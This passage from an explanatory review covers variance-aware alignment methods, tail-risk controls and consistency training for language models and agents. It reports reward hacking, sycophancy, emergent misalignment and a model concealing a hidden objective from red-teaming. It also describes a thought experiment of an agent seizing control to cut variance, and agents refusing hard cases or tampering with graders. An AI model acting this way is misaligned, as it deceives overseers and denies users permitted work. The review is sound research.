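This is close to the ordinary average when k is small and approaches the lowest score as k grows. An answer that scores +2 for accuracy and −2 for safety has an average of 0, the same as one that scores 0 on both. When k is 1, the first answer gets −1.32 and the second still gets 0.

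On HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reached an average score of 0.254 with RVPO and 0.207 with a similar method that used the ordinary average. By the end of training, these scores had fallen to 0.217 and 0.042, so RVPO preserved much more of what the model had learned. A simpler method, in which a judge gave each answer one overall score, reached 0.242, and the difference between this and RVPO's 0.254 was within the variation between training runs.

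RVPO can also give too much weight to an unreliable score. When Montero and colleagues replaced one requirement's labels with random ones, RVPO gave that requirement about 1.2 times an equal share of the weight. Using only the lowest score would have given it 2.1 times an equal share.

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that targets disagreement between raters without retraining the model. The model writes several candidate answers, and DARC chooses one by applying the same kind of formula to different people's ratings. An answer rated 9, 9, 9 and 1 has an average of 7, but with k at 1 the formula gives 2.4. DARC would therefore choose an answer that all four people rated 6 over this one. If human ratings aren't available, DARC measures how much a reward model's score changes when the answer is reworded in the same style.

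In tests with human raters, choosing the candidate with the highest estimated average gave a mean rating of 7.56, and the worst tenth of prompts averaged 6.73. The best version of DARC raised these figures to 8.08 and 7.62. A cautious method like this can beat one that aims for the highest average because the candidate with the highest estimate is often overestimated. Avoiding answers with uncertain scores can correct for this.

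For models already trained with a version of DPO designed for unreliable preferences, adding DARC raised the average for the worst tenth of prompts from 7.20 to 7.60 and barely changed the mean, which went from 8.17 to 8.15. The models that wrote the candidates had 7 to 14 billion parameters.

A third kind of variance comes from the reward model. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The ten gave widely varying scores to one simple answer about who created Superman. Variance-aware policy optimization uses such disagreement to decide how far to trust a reward. It maximises

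E[R(y)] − β · E[σ²(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

where R(y) is the estimated reward and σ²(y) is its variance. The second term is the usual KL penalty, except that outputs with uncertain rewards count for more. Training therefore changes their probabilities less.

In a simulation with three possible answers, ordinary training left the model worse than before in 39% of trials, compared with 0.15% for the variance-aware method. Banerjee and colleagues also trained 80 copies of several small models with each method. The average reward varied less between the copies trained with the variance-aware method. This helps a developer who can run training only once, but it doesn't show that each copy's answers vary less. The method may also preserve some dangerous answers, because training lowers a dangerous answer's probability less when the reward models give it conflicting scores.

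| Method | Scores it compares | What low variance means |
|---|---|---|
| RVPO | Scores for different requirements on one answer | The answer meets them about equally well |
| DARC | Different people's ratings of one answer | People agree about the answer |
| Variance-aware policy optimization | Different estimates of one answer's reward | The estimated reward is more certain |

All three methods assess one answer at a time, so a model could do well on all of them and still give a good answer on one run and a dangerous one on the next. Better choices may reduce such failures, but whether they do must be tested separately. For example, in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) used a reward model that predicts a range of scores instead of one, and found that models trained cautiously with it gave fewer extremely negative responses.

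*Risk-Aware Direct Preference Optimization Under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "risk" to mean the danger that a model drifts too far from its starting point during training, rather than the danger of bad outputs.

### Bounding the tail without retraining

A company that rents a model usually can't change how the developer trained it, but it can control which outputs reach users. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to set such controls so that the average loss among the worst outputs stays below a chosen limit with high confidence. The method works even when the model's parameters are hidden.

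An automatic scoring model may not match people's judgments about which outputs are harmful, so the company needs a calibration set of outputs that people have also rated. For example, it could use this set to choose a cut-off for the automatic score and withhold any output that fails it. A stricter cut-off removes more harmful outputs but also more good ones. If the scoring model gives B's zeros and B's ordinary answers the same score, no cut-off can separate them. The human ratings will show this as long as the calibration set contains some of the zeros.

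To estimate losses on the worst outputs, the method sorts the losses in the calibration set and takes a weighted average, with more weight on the largest ones. For the worst 5% of 1,000 outputs, this is the average of the 50 largest losses. The estimate for the worst 1% of 500 outputs depends on only five losses, so a company that cares about rarer failures needs many more human ratings.

Like other conformal methods, this one assumes that the calibration examples and later use come from the same distribution. It also treats the human ratings as correct. Suppose a company requires the worst 5% of outputs to average at least 60, and model B meets this with an average of 64.8. If the prompts on which B scores zero become twice as common, the average falls to 48.6. The guarantee no longer applies, and the company must recalibrate with prompts that match the new use.

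## Consistent errors: why agreement is not correctness

Human ratings are expensive, so developers look for cheaper signs that an output is good. One of the cheapest is agreement among a model's answers. Developers ask the same question several times and trust the most common answer, or they train the model until its answers agree. The main objection to consistency as a target is that a model can be consistently wrong. An agent that fails every task on every run gets a perfect outcome-consistency score, and majority voting made models less accurate on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. If a model consistently flatters or deceives its users, training it to vary less may entrench that behavior.

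### Errors that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common such errors are in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further answers, sampled at temperature 0.5, all meant the same as the wrong answer. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more. If larger models' answers vary less, some of their self-consistent errors may be ones that a smaller model would have made only some of the time.

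A common way to detect errors is to sample several answers and measure how much their meanings differ. Tan and colleagues scored detectors by how often they rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. The sampling method scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The second result was almost inevitable, because the researchers had picked out errors where the samples agreed. More worryingly, other detectors also did worse on self-consistent errors. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, a classifier that read the model's internal activity fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

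Errors on longer tasks look different. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats, such as a preference for one particular wrong option, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. In tests on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted. As Qwen3 models grew, their remaining errors became more repeatable on easy questions and less repeatable on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. This fits the findings of Tan and colleagues, who used short trivia and science questions.

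The objection therefore seems to matter most for short answers and less for long tasks, where erratic failure is the larger problem. But Hägele and colleagues believe that in their tests the training objective closely matched what the developers wanted. They worry that bias would come to dominate where the objective and the developers' intent differ. Sycophancy is an example, because people who rate answers may prefer to hear that they are right.

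### Training on agreement

Some developers train models without an answer key by rewarding whichever answer is most common among several samples. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues that the model then converges on the answer it already thinks most likely, even when that answer is wrong. For questions with two possible answers, *Co-RL* (2026) derives how the chance p of a correct answer changes during training:

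dp/dt = c · p(1 − p) · G(p)

Here c is the speed of learning, and G(p) is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. A model that starts at 51% drifts towards always being right, and one that starts at 49% drifts towards always being wrong.

These wrong votes may do little harm beyond the questions they affect. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compares the directions in which flawed and correct rewards push a small Qwen model. A value of 1 means the directions match, and a negative value means that training pushes the model away from the right answers. When 20% of the rewards were wrong at random, the value was about 1. When the errors instead followed the same rule across prompts, the value was 0.29 with 20% of rewards wrong and −0.13 with 31% wrong. Majority votes mostly go wrong in ways specific to each prompt, so their errors tend to cancel out. A habit of agreeing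 with the user is the same on every prompt, so it would probably do more damage.

Consistency training methods push a model towards similar outputs across related prompts or repeated samples, usually without correct answers to learn from. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used them to make models ignore irrelevant parts of a prompt. They added a cue to a plain question, such as a user's preference for a wrong answer. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) teaches the model to respond to the version with the cue as it responded to the plain one. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead makes the model's internal activity similar for both versions. On Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both methods reduced sycophancy, and BCT did so without lowering scores on a general knowledge test.

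Consistency training works when the model answers the plain question well. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tests what happens when the model already misbehaves.

### Seven methods and 108 misbehaving models

Africa and Mani, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, fine-tuned seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to show one of four faults:

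- **Reward hacking** is getting a high score by exploiting the way a task is graded instead of doing the task, for example by writing a program that simply contains the expected test results.
- **Emergent misalignment** is broad misbehaviour that appears after narrow training. These models learned to give risky financial advice, and the test asked about other matters, such as what they would do as ruler of the world.
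- **Sycophancy** is agreeing with users even when they are wrong. The models trained on about 20 arithmetic exchanges in which the user was right and the model confirmed it. The test was whether they would also confirm wrong answers.
- **Spurious correlation** is reliance on a misleading shortcut. These models learned to rate restaurant reviews as positive if they mentioned the ambiance.

This produced 108 starting models, or 27 for each fault. In five of the seven consistency methods, all except BCT and ACT, Africa and Mani trained the starting model on examples it had written itself. In self-confidence, the model wrote three answers and kept the one to which it gave the highest probability per token. In diverse decoding, it produced three answers with different sampling procedures, and a separate ranking model chose one. Multi-view consistency kept an answer only if it matched the model's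 answer in another format. In self-refinement, the model revised a draft, and in self-rewarding, it graded its own answer and attached the grade.

The table shows the average rate of each fault before consistency training, the share of all runs in which the rate fell, and the average change in percentage points for models with up to 20 billion parameters:

| Fault | Rate before | Runs in which it fell | Change, five self-labelling methods | Change, BCT | Change, ACT |
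|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | 63% | −9.1 | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | 72% | −1.8 | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | 50% | −0.3 | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 78% | 25% | +4.2 | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The same kind of training can therefore reduce one fault and increase another. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes brittle behaviour, which changes with the prompt or sampling, and strengthens behaviour that stays the same. In their models, reward hacking took many forms, whereas sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise. The new training examples written by an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This is only indirect evidence, because comparing two models doesn't show how stable either one is. The sycophancy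 prompts were also all similar arithmetic questions, which would make the answers more alike. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* gives some independent support, since the model it describes learned tricks for particular contexts, with only a slight general tendency to cheat.

The increase in sycophancy is less general than it appears in the table. With the self-labelling methods, it averaged 19.8 points for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and −0.2 for the version already trained to follow instructions. Since the average over all five smaller models was about 4 points, the other three must have averaged less than one point. The 174 sycophancy runs also came from at most 27 starting models, so they aren't independent, and the study's very small p-values overstate the certainty.

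The large reductions from BCT and ACT also call for caution. After these methods, average scores on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test, were 0.26 and 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing, compared with about 0.52 after the other five methods. A model that has lost most of its knowledge may also have lost the ability to cheat. The true loss is uncertain because these scores are hard to reconcile with the study's separate averages for each model. Irpan and colleagues found no such loss.

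The results on emergent misalignment are only mildly encouraging for the worst answers. GPT-4o rated how well each answer fitted human values on a scale from 0 to 100. In a re-analysis of 75 runs, the share of answers rated below 40 fell by 6.7 percentage points, but the share below 20 fell by only 1.6. Most of the improvement was therefore in borderline answers, those rated between 20 and 40. On StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, the average score worsened from 0.003 to 0.113.

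### Choosing the highest-scoring answer

Africa and Mani also prove a result about methods that draw k answers and keep the one with the highest score. The score could be the model's own confidence or a rating from another model. Let

η(s) = P(the answer misbehaves | its score is s)

If η never falls as the score rises, increasing k can't lower the rate of misbehaviour. If η never rises with the score, increasing k can't raise that rate. The proof uses the fact that the highest of k scores tends to be higher than a single score, so selection makes the output more like high-scoring answers.

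Suppose a model flatters the user in 60% of its answers and is honest in 40%. It writes two answers and keeps the one with the higher score. If flattery always scores higher, the model keeps an honest answer only when both are honest, which happens 16% of the time, so 84% of the answers it keeps are flattering. If honesty always scores higher, it keeps a flattering answer only when both are flattering, which happens 36% of the time. With four answers, the flattery rates become 97% and 13%. If the score is unrelated to flattery, the rate stays at 60% however many answers the model writes.

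The third case is closest to what Africa and Mani found. For one 70-billion-parameter model, the rate of reward hacking ranged only from 47% to 56% across groups of answers with different scores. Always picking from the best or worst group would have changed the rate by about five points. On Llama-3.1-8B, drawing a single answer reduced reward hacking about as much as, or more than, choosing from up to 16 answers.

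They conclude that the main cause is retraining on the model's own outputs, whose distribution differs from the one the model started with. To test this, they trained models on the single most probable answer to each prompt, with no scoring or selection. Reward hacking fell in 70% of runs, by an average of 7.1 points, and emergent misalignment fell in 80%, by 0.8 points. Much of the benefit credited to consistency may therefore come from ordinary self-training. Diverse decoding was an exception and reduced reward hacking much more.

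The source of the answers also mattered. Replacing half of them with answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that hadn't learned to misbehave raised the reported reduction in reward hacking from 19.5% to 39%. Using answers from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model instead lowered the reduction from 24.9% to 2.4%. Africa and Mani can only guess why the stronger model's answers didn't make better training data.

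Sycophancy fell by an average of 0.7 points with self-training alone, so the researchers infer that the scoring and selection steps caused the increase, but the evidence is weak. Only multi-view consistency differed significantly from plain self-training. It filters answers by agreement instead of choosing the one with the highest score, so the proposition doesn't explain its result. When a separate reward model chose the answers, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, but the average rise was just 1.5 points.

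Results on small models may not carry over to larger ones. In models with 70 billion parameters, reward hacking didn't fall in any of ten runs and rose by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Each set of ten runs came from only two starting models, so these results don't establish a trend, but they are a reason to test at the intended scale. Africa and Mani also didn't test models that scheme or deceive, though they expect such behaviour to be stable. They don't report whether their models' repeated answers became more alike, so the study is more direct evidence that certain training methods are dangerous than that low variance itself is.

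Later research that Africa co-wrote is more favourable to consistency training. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports promising results against four more kinds of misbehaviour with no loss of capability. According to a summary of the work, *Two more methods for consistency training*, the best method depends on the threat, and some also suppress harmless behaviour.

### An agent that values steadiness

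Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, raises a different worry. It might seem safer to give an agent a modest target, such as making 15 widgets, than to have it make as many as possible. Suppose its reward is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. Its expected reward is then

−Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

which is Taguchi's loss with the sign reversed. An agent that already averages 15 widgets can improve only by reducing the variance. If the standard deviation is 2, the expected reward is −4, and eliminating all variation would raise it to 0. The agent therefore has a reason to build spare capacity, take control of its suppliers and, if it is powerful enough, remove people who might interfere.

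This agent values low variance in the world. When a developer compares two chatbots and releases the one with steadier quality, the developer is the one who prefers steadiness, and the chatbot needn't have any goal concerning variance. A chatbot that only answers separate questions also has little opportunity to control its surroundings. Armstrong's argument gives no reason to prefer average quality as a target either, since he thinks an agent told to maximise something has a reason to seek control too.

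The argument does apply when a developer uses reinforcement learning to reward an agent for steady results over time and the agent can influence what is measured. A customer-service agent could keep its scores steady by turning away difficult cases or interfering with the grader. Selection could favour turning away difficult cases even if no agent had steadiness as a goal, since the agent with the least variable scores among a hundred candidates may be the one that refuses the hardest requests. Developers can guard against this by testing every candidate on the same tasks, counting needless refusals as failures and preventing agents from interfering with the grader. Armstrong's case is a thought experiment, so it identifies an incentive without showing how strong it would be in practice.

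### When stable faults are easier to correct

Supporters of consistency can reply that a stable fault is easier to find, predict and correct than an erratic one. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that models should be trained to be consistent across related prompts, partly because this would make them more predictable and easier to audit. They accept that a model could meet this target by giving evasive answers that never contradict each other, so they recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training for helpfulness.

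Some evidence suggests that people can work around a predictable fault. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which people played a strategy game with AI assistants that had been given deliberate faults. One assistant stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could lure enemies out of that area. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better teammate than a more capable one.

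A stable fault is easy to predict only if people can recognise the conditions that trigger it. The players could see the assistant fail, but many users can't. A sycophantic model fails by agreeing with users when they are wrong, and they usually don't know they are wrong. Knowing that the model does this therefore doesn't help them decide which answers to distrust.

Finding a consistent error also requires a check that doesn't make the same error. One run per prompt is enough to expose an error that occurs every time, provided the test includes a prompt that triggers it and someone knows the right answer. A second model can help because it may not make the same errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues added a second model's internal activity to their classifier, its score on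 Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent science errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

Using several human reviewers offers less protection than it seems to, because people tend to be wrong on the same cases. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) compares how often three people were all wrong with how often this would happen if their errors were independent. The actual rate was 39 times the expected rate for labelling images, and 2.7 times the expected rate both for judging emotions in video clips and for forecasting events. Forecasters who could see their teammates' predictions were also wrong together more often than forecasters from different teams. Reviewers should therefore record their judgements before they see anyone else's.

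A model may also hide a stable fault. Anthropic trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting the biases of reward models. The objective was stable, but the model concealed it from automated red-teaming, and its visible behaviour contained too little evidence for the testers to find it.

Erratic errors are sometimes easier to correct than consistent ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging ten cut it by about 90%, but the bias didn't change. A company that can ask ten times may therefore prefer erratic errors, though the case for consistent ones is stronger when an agent's actions are hard to undo.

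Fixing a consistent error usually requires changing the model or adding a guardrail, and success on the original prompts doesn't prove that the error is gone. In notes on an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, Qureshi reports that common remedies, such as adding good training data, may hide misalignment instead of removing it, so that the model behaves well on familiar prompts but badly on others.

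Consistency training may help with this problem, since it can extend good behaviour from ordinary prompts to unusual ones. In *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*, Gautam and Shah used it as the second stage of a treatment for misbehaviour that appears only under certain prompts. When a system prompt told the treated models to be malicious and evil, they misbehaved about 11% to 17% of the time, compared with an average of 60% for the three original models.

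## When spread and the tail should outweigh the mean

A company choosing a model should give extra weight to how much quality varies and how bad the worst outputs are, because a bad output does more harm than a good one does good, and the person who receives it often can't tell that it is bad. An average score hides this harm because many slightly better answers can make up for a disaster. Consistency alone isn't enough reason to look beyond the average, since a model can be consistently wrong.

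### What a bad output costs

Model A scores 70 or 90 with equal probability, for an average of 80. Model B scores 81 on 99% of its outputs and zero on the rest, for an average of 80.19. A becomes the better choice if B's zeros are harmful enough to count as less than −19.

Whether real failures cost that much depends on what the model is used for. Zellinger and Thomson (2025) define the price of error in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* as the amount an organisation would pay to avoid one mistake by its model. They suggest about $1 for search on a shopping site and more than $100 for medical note-taking.

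One estimate of the cost of an error in medical diagnosis starts from malpractice suits. It assumes that a suit costs $500,000, that a doctor faces one for every 100,000 diagnoses, and that two thirds of suits follow a genuine error. If one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, about one error in 1,500 leads to a suit, so an error costs $333 on average. The same source also gives a rounder figure of $1,000.

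If each point of quality were worth one cent to the company, the break-even cost for B's zeros would be 19 cents, far below any of these prices. But in a brainstorming session, a useless suggestion wastes a few seconds.

Assigning the same price to every error also ignores how severe each one is. Rabanser and colleagues describe two hypothetical file-management agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks. When the first fails, it puts a file in the wrong folder, but the second has permanently deleted shared documents. A company would have to price these failures separately to see that the first agent is better.

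### Whether anyone notices

A failure does much less harm if the user spots it. Suppose B's zeros occur at random, and users recognise nine out of ten of them and ask again. Then only about one in 1,000 of the answers they rely on is a zero, and B's average rises to 80.92. Ignoring the time spent asking again, A becomes the better choice only if the extra penalty for an unnoticed zero exceeds about 910 points, instead of 19.

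Models often give no sign that an answer is wrong. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested them on multiple-choice questions about legal holdings, the rulings for which lawyers cite a case. In 1,670 of the questions, none of the answer choices was correct, so the model should have declined to choose. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which got 88% of the original questions right, still picked a holding in 37.8% of these. GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, did so in 85.6%. A lawyer who looked up the case would catch the mistake, but a client probably wouldn't.

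Asking a model how confident it is only partly helps in deciding which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues had agents rate their confidence after each task, and recent models' ratings match their actual success rates better than earlier models' did. But an agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its ratings don't show which results are likely to be wrong. To show that, the ratings must be higher for successes than for failures. Agents have generally become better at this in the customer-service tests but not on the more open-ended GAIA tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones.

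Human review can also weaken as models improve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of research showing that people who supervise competent automated systems tend to become slow and disengaged, and to approve actions by reflex. Reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of failures when a model fails once in 1,000 outputs than when it fails once in ten.

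The claim that users can't recognise bad outputs is strong for unfamiliar subjects and long tasks, but weak where checking is easy, such as when a programmer can run a test.

### If the score counted every cost

An average hides harmful failures only when the scores leave out their harm. If each output's score included all the good and harm that followed from it, the mean would be enough. For example, if we subtract another 500 points for each zero, B's average falls to 75.19, which is below A's, so we can choose A without calculating a variance or a CVaR.

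A tail rule can even lead to a worse choice. If the extra penalty for a zero were only 5 points, B would still be better by 0.14 points per output. A buyer who compared the worst 1% of outputs would choose A and lose 140,000 points over a million outputs.

Zellinger and Thomson use expected costs throughout, choosing the model with the lowest average total cost per query, which includes running the model, the user's waiting time and any error. On difficult mathematics questions, the reasoning models they tested in 2025 were the better choice once an error cost more than one cent, if waiting cost nothing. If each minute of waiting cost $10, that threshold rose to $10.

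A company using this method needs to know only which side of the threshold it is on. When the price is uncertain, Zellinger and Thomson suggest finding the best model for a range of prices, and note that the same model is often best across a wide range. A company that puts the extra penalty for a zero anywhere between 100 and 10,000 points should choose A over B without estimating the penalty more precisely.

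This is a sound objection to tail rules when a company knows roughly what its failures cost and pays for them itself. It loses force as failures become rarer. If a model like B scored zero with probability p and 81 otherwise, the break-even cost would be

1/p − 81

points. That is 19 points for a rate of 1%, 9,919 for one in 10,000 and about a million for one in a million. For rare failures, the choice therefore depends on a very large cost that the company may never have observed.

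The company may not know the rate either. After 300 outputs without a zero, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, so the break-even cost could be as low as 19 points or far higher. An expected cost calculated from two such guesses looks more precise than it is. A limit on the failure rate also requires testing, but the company only has to decide which failures to limit and how often it could tolerate them.

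### Costs that an average handles badly

Some failures can't be undone. Hsu and colleagues sort the actions of financial agents into twelve classes, mostly by how hard they are to reverse. Drafting a memo is fully reversible, while releasing a wire transfer is not. They consider a fully autonomous agent that only reads data less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, unless the data is sensitive.

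When errors are reversible, a company can release a model, record what the errors cost and correct its estimates. When an error is irreversible, the company may not learn its cost until the damage is done. A company could in principle include its own bankruptcy in the expected cost. But if a single zero would ruin the company, it has an even chance of ruin within 69 outputs from B, so it is unlikely to reach the millions of outputs over which it would benefit from B's higher average.

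Failures can also affect many users at once. If a service gives 100,000 answers a day and each has an independent 1% chance of failing, about 1,000 will fail on a typical day, and rarely more than 1,100. If a shared fault instead ruins every answer on one day in 100, the average is still 1,000 failures a day. A support team that can repair 1,000 mistakes a day would cope with the first service but be overwhelmed by the second. If the harm done in a day rose with the square of the number of failures, the second service would do about 100 times as much harm on average.

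An average can capture this if the company calculates the cost of whole days instead of single answers, but that requires knowing which faults its agents share. Hsu and colleagues warn that when a bank builds many agents on one platform, all of them can have the same compromised tool or overly broad permissions, and assessing each agent separately wouldn't reveal this.

Finally, the people harmed by a bad output may not be the ones who chose the model. Among 100 users of B, 99 get one point more than A's average and one gets 80 points less. B's total is 19 points higher, but the gains and the loss go to different people. Similarly, the $333 price based on malpractice payouts includes nothing for patients who never sue.

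Even if the price put on a failure included the injuries of the people it harms, that wouldn't settle whether a company may expose people to a risk they haven't accepted for a benefit that goes mostly to others. A limit on severe failures gives every user some protection, however much others gain. Aviation regulators set such a limit. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which applies regardless of how good the average flight is.

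### When spread matters by itself

These reasons all support limiting the worst outputs, but not penalizing spread, since A has the larger variance yet never fails badly. The case for reducing spread itself is narrower.

One reason is equal treatment. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that approves the same refund request on three attempts and refuses it on two. Even if each decision were defensible, customers in the same position would get different results, which could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims.

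Spread also matters for planning. An agent might use 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on the next for an identical request, which makes its costs hard to budget. An agent that does the same work in a different order each time is also harder to audit. In these cases, the company should measure the spread it cares about, such as the variation in cost per run, because the variance of quality scores wouldn't reveal it.

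### Uses in which variation helps

If a user can draw several outputs and keep the best, A's variation becomes an advantage. With four draws, A produces at least one 90 unless all four score 70, which happens one time in 16. The best of the four therefore averages 88.75. For B it averages about 81, because B's outputs don't score any higher.

Choosing the best of several outputs requires a selector, human or automated, that can recognise it. Suppose the selector finds the best output with probability q and otherwise picks at random. A then averages 80 + 8.75q and B about 80.19 + 0.81q, so A is ahead once q exceeds about 2.4%. Even a poor selector is enough, provided its mistakes are random. If it favours flattery over honesty, the results get worse as the number of draws grows.

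Spread can matter more than the mean when a model searches for a solution over several attempts. Slocum and colleagues describe a hard geometry problem that can be solved only with coordinates. In their example, 60% of the answers people preferred in training reasoned from the figure instead. With β at 0.1, ideal preference training would cut the share of attempts that use coordinates from 40% to 1.7%, and the chance that at least one of 16 attempts uses them from nearly 100% to 24%. In their experiments, training that preserved more variety raised accuracy on difficult mathematics problems when the best of several attempts counted.

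The case is less clear for questions on which people hold different values. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. A model that gives the first answer 99% of the time misrepresents the public. If it instead drew its answers at random in the survey's proportions, each user would still get only one view. An answer that sets out all four positions would inform every user, and the model could give it every time. Variety between outputs matters more when the model stands in for a population, as in simulated surveys.

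### Reliability as a requirement for release

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that benchmarks run each task several times, vary the wording and the software environment, and repeat the tests as conditions change. They also recommend that developers design agents for reliability directly. Calibration and safety have improved noticeably in recent models, perhaps because developers aimed at them, while consistency has improved little.

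Under their third recommendation, a company could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a trial to live use, and investigate incidents afterwards as safety-critical industries do.

Fourth, consistency requirements should rise with autonomy. An inconsistent suggestion is only a nuisance when a programmer reviews the assistant's code, but when an agent issues refunds unattended, no one catches its failures before they take effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. This reasoning assumes that reviewers actually check the agent's work, and they tend to stop doing so as the agent improves.

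Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measure, against the possible objection that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They accept the objection for a model that never fails, but current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises. At 90% accuracy, an agent's outcome-consistency score can lie anywhere between 0.64 and 1. At 99%, it can't fall below 0.96, so measuring it separately adds little. High accuracy doesn't make a separate measure of harm less useful, though, because a model can be 99% accurate and still delete a database in the other 1% of cases.

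The other objection is that reliability isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time is consistent but nearly useless. Rabanser and colleagues reply that companies can drop or reweight the measures that don't suit their use. That is reasonable, but it also allows a company to drop a measure because its agent failed it. They warn that companies could game such scores or use them to justify releasing an agent too early. Fixing the requirements before testing would reduce the temptation.

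### Minimum results for financial agents

Hsu and colleagues build that safeguard into their proposal, a working draft from September 2026. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. Under the proposal, a bank would issue a profile for each agent, stating how autonomously it works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it.

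Before testing, the bank sets minimum results, called floors, for particular measures. An agent that fails a safety floor gets no profile, however good its average performance. The draft also keeps the results separate instead of combining them into one score.

One example is an agent that investigates alerts about possible financial crime and recommends what to do. It must not invent facts in its written account, and it must not try to close a case, file a report with regulators or contact a customer. A coding agent must not attempt any catastrophic action or leave any tool in a state from which the bank can't recover it. It must also recognise often enough when a request is outside its job. Both agents' profiles expire after a month, or sooner if the bank makes a material change to the model, its tools or its controls.

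The proposal also tests the human reviewers. If a bank relies on people to approve an agent's actions, the logs should show that the reviewers take time, make edits and sometimes refuse. Testers can submit harmless but incorrect actions for approval to see whether the reviewers catch them. If the reviewers approve by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous than the bank intended.

A floor of zero failures is stricter when it covers more runs. An agent that invents a fact in 1% of its reports still has a 5% chance of passing 300 runs. The draft doesn't settle how many runs to require. It offers no results from real deployments, so it is still unknown whether floors predict which agents will cause harm.

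### How much companies leave to agents

Companies were cautious about AI agents in 2025. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agents in live or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. In 68% of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Reliability was the main difficulty, and teams dealt with it by restricting what the agent could do. The sample leaned towards people in the researchers' professional networks. Fortune (2025) reported a vendor-sponsored survey in which only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run their core processes.

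*Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that every wholesale firm and 90% of retailers in its survey let agents look up information but not act on it. Three months later, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% could audit every action. The surveys covered different firms, so the difference between their results doesn't measure how quickly practice changed.

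EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) describes a larger survey, of 1,754 business and government leaders. Agents could make or approve material business decisions at 41% of organisations and initiate financial transactions at 21%. In the past year, 99% of respondents had at least one reported problem or near miss, but the survey didn't measure severity, so this figure is weak evidence about the tail. Only 6% could monitor, detect and recover from failures across most or all of their agents.

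Some companies appear to have pulled back from letting AI agents change live systems based on automated tests alone. Among organisations that deploy autonomous agents, 56% allowed some of these changes in August or were building towards doing so, down from 75% in July (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The share was about two thirds in an earlier round, which Machine Learning Times republished, so the figures don't form a steady trend. Each round also drew on a separate group of volunteers, with only 140 in August.

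In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release had seen an AI feature pass the tests and then fail a customer within the past year. This supports the claim that ordinary test scores miss failures that matter, though the survey doesn't show how often these failures happened or whether checking the worst outputs more closely would have caught them.

### A rule for each use

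A company can apply these considerations in order, first setting a limit on unacceptable failures and ruling out any model that exceeds it. It then chooses the remaining model with the best average score, counting the known harm from ordinary errors in that score. If someone will choose among several outputs, the company compares models by the average quality of the output that person would choose, rather than the average quality of single outputs.

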